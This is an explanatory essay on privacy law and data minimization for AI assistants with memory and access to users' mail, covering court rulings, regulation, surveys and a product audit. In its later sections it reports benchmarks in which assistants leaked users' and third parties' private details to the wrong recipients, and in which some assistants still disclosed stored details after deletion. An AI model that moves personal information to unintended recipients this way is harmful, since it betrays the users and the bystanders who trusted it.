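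The ruling is about legal bases, so it did not ban combining data. Meta could still ask for consent, as long as it offered people who refused an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. But the usual arguments for a shared context layer are that it makes a product more personal and helps a company's products work better together, and the Court found neither sufficient to show that the contract required the data.

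In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court held that minimization forbids a platform from using all the personal data it has gathered about someone for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between kinds of data. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received ads aimed at gay people. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion but not on his Facebook profile. The Court held that this public mention did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation from outside apps and websites.

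The Court did not say how long Meta could keep data or which kinds it had to leave out, and the ruling covers only advertising. A memory feature that keeps everything indefinitely looks similar, but a court could reasonably treat it differently because many users want an assistant to remember them for years, and hardly anyone wants that from an advertiser.

In *Mousse* (2025), an association of that name challenged SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, for making customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The Court held that the company didn't need a title to sell a ticket, because it could write to customers politely without one. The company also had night trains with compartments reserved for women, but the Court held that this could not justify asking every customer on every route for a title.

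*Mousse* suggests that a need in some cases justifies access only in those cases. This would limit the usual defense of mailbox access for AI features, which is that some requests need it. The Court added that a customer's right to object has no bearing on whether the data was necessary. By the same reasoning, a company could not show that a memory feature's data is necessary by noting that users can turn the feature off.

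### Rules in the United States and the Digital Markets Act

In the United States, data minimization rules come mainly from the states, and they differ most in who decides what the data is for. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership lists 16 states, including Texas and Virginia, that limit collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed. A company can largely comply with such a law by writing a broad privacy notice.

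California's regulations instead use the expectations of a reasonable consumer as the test. Those depend on the person's relationship with the business, the kind and amount of data, how the business got it, how clearly the business explained its purpose, and how obvious it is that other companies are involved. Even for an expected purpose, the business has to consider the minimum data needed and the possible harm. In one example from the regulations, a communication app asks for a person's contact list so that they can call someone. The person probably expects the app to use the list to reach the contact they picked. A reply feature that reads a whole mailbox to answer one friend is very similar.

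Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2025, is stricter. A company may collect only the data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service that the person requested. It may collect sensitive data, such as health data, only when strictly necessary. Congress and other states had considered and rejected this standard by the end of 2025. The law also refers to a request by the person the data is about. Read literally, this poses a problem for any assistant that processes emails from a user's friend, because the friend didn't request anything.

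The EU's Digital Markets Act takes another approach, which applies only to a few very large platform companies it calls gatekeepers, including Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a core service, such as Google Search, with data from its other services unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the company can't ask again for the same purpose within a year. The rule would apply to connecting Gmail to AI Mode. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule because people who didn't want Meta to combine their data for advertising had to pay for a subscription.

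| Rule | Limit on the data | Who mainly sets the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | What specified purposes make necessary | The company, subject to regulators and courts |
| Texas, Virginia and 14 other states | What disclosed purposes make reasonably necessary | The company, in its privacy notice |
| California | What expected purposes make reasonably necessary | The company, within what consumers would expect |
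| Maryland | What a requested product makes reasonably necessary | The customer, by requesting the product |
| Digital Markets Act | No combining across services without consent | The user, from the choices on offer |

California's test has a weakness that Maryland's lacks. Expectations follow practice, so once most assistants read people's mail, a reasonable consumer will expect it.

### The dinner invitation under two purposes

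If a regulator applied the GDPR to the feature that answers the friend's dinner invitation, the company could describe the feature's purpose as "draft this reply" or as "provide an assistant that knows you". The table shows how the regulator would probably judge the use of the same data under each description.

| Data | "Draft this reply" | "An assistant that knows you" |
|---|---|---|
| The friend's message | Necessary | Necessary |
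| Whether Friday evening is free | Necessary | Necessary |
| A few earlier messages to this friend | Arguable, for matching the user's style | Necessary |
| The rest of the mailbox | Not necessary | Arguably necessary |
| The photo library | Not necessary | Arguably necessary |
| Notes kept after the reply | Not necessary | Arguably necessary |

Under the narrow purpose, reading the whole mailbox fails because there is a less intrusive alternative: the message and one calendar entry are enough for a decent draft. The company could answer that searching the mailbox sometimes turns up a trip abroad that is missing from the calendar. It would then have to show how often this happens and, after *Mousse*, explain why a rare need justifies searching everyone's mail.

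The French regulator, CNIL, refused a pharmaceutical company's request for the medical records of every active patient at the centers taking part in a prostate cancer study, according to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership. CNIL found the request disproportionate because most of those patients didn't have prostate cancer. Similarly, most of the messages in a mailbox are irrelevant when an AI feature only needs the details of a dinner on Friday.

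Privacy law judges whether data is necessary by the purpose for which it is collected. If an AI assistant's purpose is to know the user, the company can call almost any fact about that person necessary. Photos show what the person eats and receipts show where they go, and both help the assistant know them. Some limits still apply, including the extra protection for health data and the rules on secondary use, but the minimization requirement itself then restricts little.

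People on both sides could probably agree on what data is needed to answer a dinner invitation, but they disagree about who defines the purpose of using the data, and how narrowly.

### How broadly a company can define the purpose

Article 5(1)(b) requires a specified purpose, so a company can't write down any purpose it likes. In 2013, the EU's privacy regulators jointly advised that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague, and "an assistant that knows you" is hardly more precise. The rule about bundled services in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* also applies to a general assistant, which finds bookings, edits pictures and drafts replies, because people can use any one of these services without the others. If a court assessed each separately, access to the mailbox would be necessary for finding a booking but not for answering the friend.

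Limiting data to a stated purpose is difficult because some people want a general assistant that can handle requests nobody thought of in advance. Separate permissions for a hundred purposes would make it tiresome to use. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues that the broad uses of AI make it hard to define a "main purpose", and that some valuable functions become apparent only later. That is a fair description of ChatGPT, but not of a reply button in Gmail, which is labeled with its purpose.

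For a general assistant, each request could define the purpose for which personal data is used, as Kochar and colleagues hope. The assistant might have ongoing access to the user's mailbox but search it only as far as the request requires, if software can reliably judge how far that is.

This approach doesn't work well for memory, because an assistant saves a fact before the request that might need it exists. Britain's privacy regulator advises AI developers not to process data merely because it might be useful later, though automatic memory does roughly that. A user who says "remember that I'm vegetarian" has supplied a purpose. But ChatGPT had created 96% of the saved memories in the study by Dash and colleagues without being asked, and it is hard to call possible future usefulness a specified purpose.

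### The industry's reading of minimization

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues that minimization means using data in proportion to a legitimate aim, and that it has never required using less data. Under this reading, an enormous dataset can be lawful if every part of it, down to a single fact, serves a purpose. Regulators agree with much of this. CNIL accepts that large volumes of data can be compatible with minimization, and two German regulators, in Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, have said that the principle does not require using less data. The German regulators point out that a developer may need a large dataset to find and correct bias in a system.

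Most of these examples, however, are about training a model. A hiring tool may need data about many groups of people to treat them fairly, but a feature that drafts a reply about dinner doesn't need the user's photo library to be fair. The think tank itself writes that models typically process less data in use than during training. *Mousse* is consistent with its principle that volume isn't the test, since the railway company lost over a single word of data.

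The proportionate reading is also stricter than companies may realize. The third step of the think tank's test requires evidence that the purpose needs all the data the company has chosen to use. In Hayashi and Shin's experiment, the most relevant 5% of a user's history worked almost as well as all of it, and Liu and colleagues found that extra records often made answers worse. A company that took the industry's own test seriously would have trouble justifying the use of the rest of a mailbox to draft a reply. The think tank's stronger claim is that companies should also be free to reuse data for socially beneficial purposes they didn't foresee. That would loosen purpose limitation, and without a fixed purpose the test can't show whether the data is necessary.

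In Bloomberg Government's *AI's Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), the privacy lawyer Reed Freeman objects that a company "can't train" a large model if it may use customers' data only for the purpose for which they provided it. This may justify reconsidering the rules for training, but a company can let a feature read a message to answer it without training on it. In the same article, the London privacy lawyer Eduardo Ustaran argues that developers can reconcile AI with minimization by choosing the data that the particular training needs, and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a competitive model with less data.

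The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives some of its money from technology companies, makes a different argument in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*. It compares a personalized assistant to a concierge and says people get frustrated when they have to give a system the same information again. It wants transparency, user control and portable data, and it wants regulators to pursue demonstrable harm rather than restrict technical capabilities. Under such a rule, regulators would not act against a reply feature with access to the whole mailbox until it caused demonstrable harm.

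Waiting for harm before regulating has advantages, because lawmakers are bad at predicting which features people will value. It works less well when the harm is a leak years later that nobody can trace to one permission. The cookie, an example from ITIF's own history of personalization, shows the risk of waiting. A Netscape engineer developed this small file, which a website stores on a visitor's computer, so that online shops could remember what was in a shopping cart. Companies soon used cookies to follow people from site to site for advertising. By the time the harm was demonstrable, much of the web depended on this tracking.

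### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on November 19, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. These changes are separate from the EU's AI Act amendments, which have been in force since July 2026, and are not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council cannot negotiate a final text with the Commission until then.

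The most relevant change is a new Article 88bis, which would confirm that a company can develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many companies already rely on this basis for training, but its legality has been disputed. The company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, provide safeguards and let people object. Sensitive data could appear in training data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

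The member states rejected one of the Commission's more far-reaching proposals, a narrower definition of personal data. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the change would "significantly narrow" the concept, as White quotes him in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In its *Ranking*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems chairs, is much more critical of the whole package. It calls the Commission's plan a free pass for using personal data in AI without consent. It has also graded more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament, many of which it thinks would weaken privacy further.

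A legitimate interest only covers data use that is necessary for it, so "free pass" overstates what the member states agreed to. The reply feature's use of data would still have to be necessary for whatever purpose the company had defined. But the word "operate" could cover memory features as well as training, and people would then have to object afterwards where they might now have to agree first.

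Another change would make the harms of broad access harder to see. Companies must now report a data breach to the regulator unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the member states' text, they would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

### What regulators have said about agents and memory

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of December 4, 2026 warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of a person's most private data. People who write to that person probably don't know that an agent may read their messages.

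The statement also reveals that several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The regulator, which didn't name the companies, told them that this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. This kind of training does happen elsewhere, since Google says it trains on summaries and excerpts of the emails that AI Mode retrieves.

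These commitments are the clearest enforcement result so far on AI and private mail, and they concern secondary use. The regulator did not bar agents from reading a whole mailbox to answer their users, and said it was still assessing other issues with agents, together with regulators in other countries.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's earlier court action on AI was also about training. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* notes that in August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court to prohibit a company's use of personal data, the first time it had used that power. The company was X, which was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok and agreed to stop. No European regulator appears to have issued a public decision fining a company because an AI feature could read more of a mailbox than its task required.

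Much of the Irish regulator's influence is out of public view. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show the regulator their products before launching them in Europe. By its own account, the Data Protection Commission (2026) dealt with about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and secured significant improvements in data minimization and other areas. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, adds that 72% of the regulator's decisions involved transparency, which is easier to check from documents than whether a feature needs the data it reads.

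The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) goes further on memory. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and the draft interprets its data protection treaty for systems built on language models. It warns that memory and "silent feedback loops" weaken people's control over consent, retention and later uses, and it mentions "personal intelligence products" as a way to build constantly updated profiles. Under the draft, a company can't make a practice lawful merely by assessing its risks, and should abandon some practices if safeguards aren't enough. However, the draft assumes that more personal data improves customization. The experiments on marginal value give little support for this assumption, which makes minimization seem to sacrifice more customization than it may.

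The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law, may also apply to AI memory. It requires consent to store information on someone's device or read it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. The rule is best known for cookie banners, but Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that it covers AI memory kept on a phone or computer, because that memory is information stored on and read from the user's device. They point out that memory on a company's servers would not be covered, even though it is often worse for privacy, so the rule could discourage the safer design.

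The member states' text would keep the consent rule and spell out that the exception for requested services covers their functions. If memory counts as a function of an assistant that someone requested, it would not need consent. The need for consent again depends on how broadly one describes the request.

### Whether the law changes products

Some products differ between places with strict and weak privacy rules, as one would expect if those rules affect products. In mid-2026, Google offered Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app to eligible users around the world, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. OpenAI doesn't offer its Computer History feature in the European Economic Area or Britain, and Meta doesn't use Europeans' conversations with its assistant for advertising.

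The list of excluded countries fits a legal explanation reasonably well. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, Switzerland has a similar law, and Nigeria adopted a data protection act in 2023. The Digital Markets Act can't be the whole reason, because it doesn't apply in those three countries. But Brazil, Canada, India and Japan also have minimization rules, and Google didn't exclude them, so having such rules is evidently not enough to keep such a product out. The likelihood of a large fine or the details of the consent rules may matter more.

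Google gave no reason for the exclusions in its overview. They could have ordinary reasons, since companies launch products in stages because of translation, testing and customer support. A delay may also end without the product changing. Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024, blaming the Digital Markets Act's requirement to work with competitors' products, and launched them there the next year. A company may also benefit if Europeans miss out on a popular feature while their politicians debate whether to relax the GDPR.

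Personal Intelligence was not available to Europeans in mid-2026. Even if the GDPR was the reason, data minimization is meant to produce a version that reads less data, not to keep the product off the market. Finding out whether the law narrows a feature's access to data would require comparing the same feature in two places, for instance what a reply button can read in Dublin and in Boston.

Google leaves Gmail's "smart features", which include suggested replies, off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, while users in the United States generally start with them on. One would expect this kind of difference from Article 25, which is largely about defaults. The default seems to affect how many people's mail the features can read, but not how much of a person's mail they can read once that person has turned them on.

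## Whether users' consent justifies broad access

AI assistants can often read users' mail because the users connected their mailboxes. A company accused of taking more data than a feature needs can answer that people want personal assistants and turn on the access themselves. This is the companies' strongest defence, since adults may generally share their own information with whomever they like, even when a feature would work with less.

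Privacy law treats consent and necessity as separate questions, so a user's agreement does not settle whether the access is legal. The argument that consent justifies the access has four premises.

1. The user knows what the feature reads.
2. Refusing access does not cost the user the feature.
3. The choice covers later uses of the data.
4. The feature involves only the user's own data.

Conclusion: The user's choice justifies the access.

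If one of these is false for a product, the access may still be acceptable, but something other than the user's consent has to justify it.

### What people say they want

Some of the demand is real. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of American adults, 20% said they used AI to write emails to people and another 23% would consider it, while 52% would not. After Google announced Gemini Spark, its always-on agent with access to mail, files and calendars, Echo Group (2026) found that 76% of 150 American consumers were at least somewhat interested. That was a small commercial poll, and people who said "I'd try it out" were not committing to use it.

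In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users whether they would be willing to give chatbots access to particular kinds of data, first in exchange for more personalized answers and then for a subscription worth $200 a month. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

| Data | For personalized answers | For a $200 subscription |
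|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

A score of 50 is neutral, so on average these users accepted something like a memory feature and firmly rejected access to their mail. Still, "access to my email" may sound worse in a survey than a feature that uses that access to find a hotel booking, and people don't always act in line with their survey answers. Among the same respondents, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

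### How much a default decides

People's behavior can depend heavily on which option they start with. This complicates any reply from companies that what people do matters more than what they say. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2013 experiment in which researchers at a shopping mall gave people either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 gift card that linked purchases to their name, then offered to swap it for the other. Of the people who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

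The design of a consent screen can affect whether people agree to share their data. In an experiment in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), people agreed to 53.2% of requests when the design favored refusal, compared with roughly nine in ten in an earlier experiment. Preselecting an answer and putting an obstacle in front of one option both affected people's choices. People who met the obstacle said they had more control over their data, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that they have it.

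Defaults also seem to matter for chatbots. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, four opted out of sharing their chats for training and five kept the default of sharing them, mostly without giving a reason. One of the five first said "I would opt out of this", but left the setting on after reading its description. PYMNTS attributes Gemini's popularity among Android users more to default placement than to a preference for the model.

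Someone who goes into the settings and connects Gmail to ChatGPT has given better evidence of wanting that access than someone who never turned off memory, which is usually on by default. This strengthens the companies' case for connectors, which survey respondents liked less.

### What users believe an assistant has stored

In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of users believed a chatbot's memory ended with the conversation. Some started new chats to make it forget. Others thought their memories became part of the model's training data, and many said they didn't know how memory worked. A person who mentions a divorce in one chat, believing the next chat starts fresh, has not knowingly agreed to let the assistant use that information in later chats.

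The companies' own descriptions can add to the confusion. Early in 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" and said they could teach it something by telling it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had asked for 4.6% of them, close to the 4% in the smaller study of donated data. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warns users about this.

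A careful user could check the list of stored memories. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested what such a list leaves out, using invented people with 83 personal details each, on subjects such as health, family and finances. Over two months in the summer of 2026, software posing as these people mentioned the details in chats with five assistants, without asking the assistants to remember them. The researchers then compared the visible memory with what each assistant revealed when asked about one detail at a time.

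| Assistant | Details in the visible memory | Details revealed by specific questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% |

Asking some assistants "what do you remember about me?" revealed little. ChatGPT mentioned 31.3% of the details in its replies, and Claude mentioned only 6.0%.

Deleting everything reduced the disclosures but did not always end them. ChatGPT still answered specific questions correctly 26.7% of the time and Copilot 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and never for Gemini. The models may have guessed some of these answers, although Jarin and colleagues chose unusual details to make that harder. They also used only two invented people, and OpenAI was replacing ChatGPT's memory system around the time of the tests. Even so, users of several of these products would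 not have known what the assistant had stored, even if they had looked at everything the product showed them.

Better information might not lead people to refuse. In an online experiment by Hugenberg and Nienstedt, participants who felt better informed were less likely to opt out of sharing data with a chatbot. This is encouraging for companies that explain themselves well. But the experiment measured how informed people felt, and the cookie study shows that people can be wrong about this.

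### The controls in 30 AI products

Users need a setting to refuse part of an assistant's access. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the AI products of 22 companies: the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies, and the makers of two other popular chatbots. Four companies had no suitable product, so the audit covered 30 products from the other 18, including developer tools and assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

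The researchers had an AI model collect privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, and checked the pages by hand. They then listed all 788 documented ways for a user, administrator or developer to stop or limit something. The table shows how many products offer at least one control of each kind, out of those to which that kind applies.

| Control | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data | 27 of 30 | 90% |
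| Turn an AI feature off | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Limit which apps, sites, files and networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| Require approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 | 64% |
| Stop the product from keeping what the user submits | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Control which connectors and other companies receive data | 18 of 30 | 60% |
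| Set how long the company keeps data | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data for ads | 14 of 29 | 48% |
| Opt out of personalized ads | 10 of 23 | 43% |
| Turn off personalization from other data | 11 of 28 | 39% |
| Stop unprompted suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 | 24% |
| Filter or mask sensitive data | 7 of 30 | 23% |
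| Limit the capture of screens and activity | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 | 20% |

Users can usually turn an AI feature off and can often restrict where an agent goes. They are much less likely to be able to keep the feature but stop it from using their other data, which is the most important choice for a reply feature with access to old mail and files.

A control may also do less than its name implies. Claude's "incognito" chats stay on Anthropic's systems for 30 days, Gemini's "temporary" chats for 72 hours and Perplexity's "incognito" threads for 24 hours. Only 40% of the settings and actions come with a statement of what happens by default, and the share is 19% for opt-outs that require a request to the company.

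The audit covers what companies document, and Kochar and colleagues did not test whether the controls work. Deletion is the most common control in the audit, yet two of the five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested still disclosed a lot after deletion. Kochar and colleagues also viewed the documentation from the United States, so they may have missed settings that exist only elsewhere. The audit covered so few products that its percentages are imprecise, and the 95% interval for human review runs from about 10% to 37%. A missing setting may sometimes be harmless, since a company that never trains on its customers' data doesn't need to offer an opt-out.

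### What refusing costs

Some drawbacks of refusing access are unavoidable. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration in which someone tells an assistant that they are vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in a later session. If the user has told the assistant to discard each session, nobody can fairly complain that it can't take those facts into account.

Other privacy losses occur because a company has tied a feature to a separate use of data. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* points out that Google ties chat history to wider reuse of the data. A person who wants to reread last week's chat may not want to help train a model, so agreeing to both is little evidence of what they think about the training.

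Other demonstrations by Kochar and colleagues suggest that companies could provide a service without using people's data for other purposes. In one, a patient asks what a blood pressure reading means, and the system also sends the conversation to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform. With all three turned off, the patient gets the same answer. In another, a classifier builds a profile of the user's health, money and housing from eight ordinary web searches. Blocking the profile leaves the search results unchanged. The prototypes don't show whether a free product could pay for itself without the advertising.

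### Agreeing to uses that don't exist yet

People can agree in advance to things they can't foresee in detail. For example, someone who signs up for a mail program presumably accepts that its search will improve. But the third premise becomes doubtful when the new use differs in kind from the one the user agreed to.

Companies sometimes change the terms after people have started using a product. Stanford University (2025) reports that in September 2025, Anthropic began using conversations with Claude for training unless the user opted out. Users can also undo their earlier choice by accident. Christakis found that with at least two providers, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out from training for the entire conversation, without telling them. With another provider, agreeing to training extends storage from 30 days to five years, although users can still delete their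 chats.

Software can limit a user's consent to the features that existed when the user gave it. In another demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, a user lets a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behavior in the background. Normally, the assistant could use both immediately. In the demonstration, the software checks a record of what the user originally approved and keeps the new tools off until the user accepts them. Under such a rule, Google's image generator would have had to ask before it started using connected photos with "no extra setup".

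Asking for consent every time would be tiresome, and Kochar and colleagues warn against repeating the web's constant cookie banners. It therefore makes sense to ask again for a new kind of use, such as tracking, but probably not for every new button that drafts text.

### The friend who sent the invitation

Suppose the dinner invitation says, "Friday at seven? It'll be quiet, Mum's just out of hospital." The user's assistant can read this because the user agreed, but neither the friend nor the friend's mother did, and the mother may never have heard of the assistant. The fourth premise is false for almost any mailbox, since much of its content is by and about other people.

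The friend has no setting to change either, because the controls in the audit are for users, administrators and developers, not for people who write to users. Avoiding AI doesn't help the friend much. If 10% of people connect their mailboxes to an AI assistant, and the friend writes to 20 people whose choices are independent, the chance that at least one assistant can read the friend's messages is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

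A friend who sends the user a message relies on the user's discretion. The user could forward it or read it aloud at work, but knows that the mother's illness is not for general discussion. A defender of broad access could say that the friend gave up control by pressing "send". But a friend who trusts the user's judgment does not necessarily trust software that the user connected to the mailbox.

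### Contextual integrity

Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a message can be fine in one setting and harmful in another. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Tran and colleagues explain that a flow has five parameters: the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes from sender to recipient.

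For example, a user emails their doctor about panic attacks before presentations. Months later, an assistant with access to the mailbox helps them write a work self-assessment, and the draft says that the user gave few presentations because of panic attacks.

| Parameter | Email to the doctor | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Panic attacks | Panic attacks |
| Subject | The user | The user |
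| Sender | The user | The assistant, in the user's name |
| Recipient | The doctor | The user's manager |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For judging performance |

Both flows involve the same information about the same person, but the second is improper because the recipient and terms have changed. Permission to "read all mail" doesn't address either change, since it gives the assistant access without specifying where the information may go next.

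The detail can also do harm without appearing in the document. If the assistant leaves presentations out of next year's goals because of the user's health but doesn't say so, the manager may conclude that the user lacks ambition. The user won't catch this by checking the draft for private details.

Some uses of the friend's message are acceptable under the theory. A reply sends the information back to the person it came from, so little changes. Saving a note about the mother's illness and using it when the user writes to someone else changes who receives the information and the terms on which it is shared.

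One weakness of relying on norms is that norms follow practice, a problem shared by California's test of what consumers expect. Another comes from a study by Tran and colleagues, who had each respondent rate 30 invented scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The purpose, the topic, and whether the recipient was a hospital or an insurance company made no detectable difference. Telling people about the collection and anonymizing the data did improve the ratings, but failing to inform people lowered the score by only about 4 points out of 100, which is only weak support for consent. Sharing conversations with a hospital scored about 41, below neutral, even when the user had consented and the data was anonymous. The respondents may have disliked the idea of anyone outside the chat getting their logs, so the results are weaker evidence about an assistant that uses the logs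 to write a letter.

### Leaks from memory into messages

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how often models send information to the wrong recipient. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, about subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. They gave a model all of a person's details as memories and had it write messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or asking a landlord to change a lease.

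GPT-5 labeled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task, judging from the viewpoints of people who care a great deal, somewhat, or hardly at all about privacy. The benchmark counts only the labels that were the same from all three viewpoints. For a typical task, about 7 details were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. Each model wrote every message five times, and another model checked which details each message revealed.

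| Model | Details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column shows the worst case across all of a person's tasks, not the leakage from a single message. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the details with one task and one attempt, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% after 40 tasks with five attempts at each. Rare errors add up over many messages, so a detail with a 1% chance of leaking in any one message has a 33% chance of leaking over 40 messages (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

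Some of the leaks closely resemble the doctor example. One message to a company's benefits coordinator included the case number of the user's divorce. Another, to a loan officer, included how much weight the user had lost. Models often identified the right subject but shared too much detail about it. For example, GPT-5 sent a financial aid office most of the financial details the office needed, along with some it didn't need.

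Adding inappropriate details to the memory steadily increased the leaks but didn't change the share of necessary details that GPT-5 included. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks but also made GPT-5 leave out more of what the recipient needed.

These models are old, and the test gave them the entire memory, while many products retrieve only part of it. The people in the test are invented, and real users might disagree with GPT-5's labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only together, and that missing labels in the released data make the results hard to reproduce. Training can also greatly reduce leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), it cut the share of details a small model leaked after 48 tasks from about 26% to less than 5%.

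Jarin and colleagues found a similar problem in a real product. When they had Gemini send emails, 71% of the stored details reached an outside recipient at least once, although the conversations had not mentioned them. These details included a miscarriage, a home address and the names of family members. The researchers set out to show that such leaks are possible, so the 71% figure does not measure how often ordinary emails cause them.

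When an AI agent system serves several people, information that is relevant to a task can still reach the wrong person. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, found that much of the information that reached the wrong person was needed for the task.

### Who pays for a leak

If the self-assessment mentions panic attacks, the user may lose a promotion. The manager will probably assume the user chose to mention them, since the user's name is on the document. The company that made the assistant may never hear about it. This is good evidence for premise 5 of the case for more context, that the harms of broad access fall on other people or come later.

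Premise 5 is weakest for embarrassing drafts that users read before sending, because a user who catches the sentence may complain or change assistants.

It is strongest for people like the friend's mother. If an assistant reveals her illness to someone she knows, she can't trace the leak to a product, and she was never a customer, so she can't take her business elsewhere. Regulators could still penalize the company, but only if someone reports the leak.

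### Whether limits are paternalistic

ITIF argues that rigid limits would deny people services they value. It points out that people spent billions of dollars a year on ringtones in the 2000s to personalize their phones, and that recommendations accounted for more than 80% of what people watched on Netflix by 2016. A person with a disability may be glad not to have to explain it to an assistant in every conversation. ITIF wants policymakers to distinguish these everyday conveniences from riskier practices such as manipulation.

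Users' consent is a strong argument against banning memory or mailbox connections. Many adults understand the risks well enough and still want the help. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% of American adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so at least some of those who use it are aware of the risk.

The argument is weaker against limits that leave the service in place. People who bought a ringtone knew what they were getting, and ITIF itself describes the personalization of that period as transparent and voluntary. Requiring an assistant to show users everything it has stored would bring it closer to that standard. Christakis proposes an option users don't have now, a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, strict limits on storage and minimal human review.

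Suppose a friend emails a user an invitation that mentions a secret about the friend's mother. Protecting the friend isn't paternalistic, because paternalism means restricting people for their own good. Users are free to share their own secrets, but that doesn't give them a right to share the mother's. However, requiring consent from everyone mentioned in a mailbox would prevent any assistant or spam filter from reading mail. It would be more practical to limit how the assistant uses what it reads. It could read the invitation to draft a reply, but could not save what it learned about the mother or mention it to anyone else.
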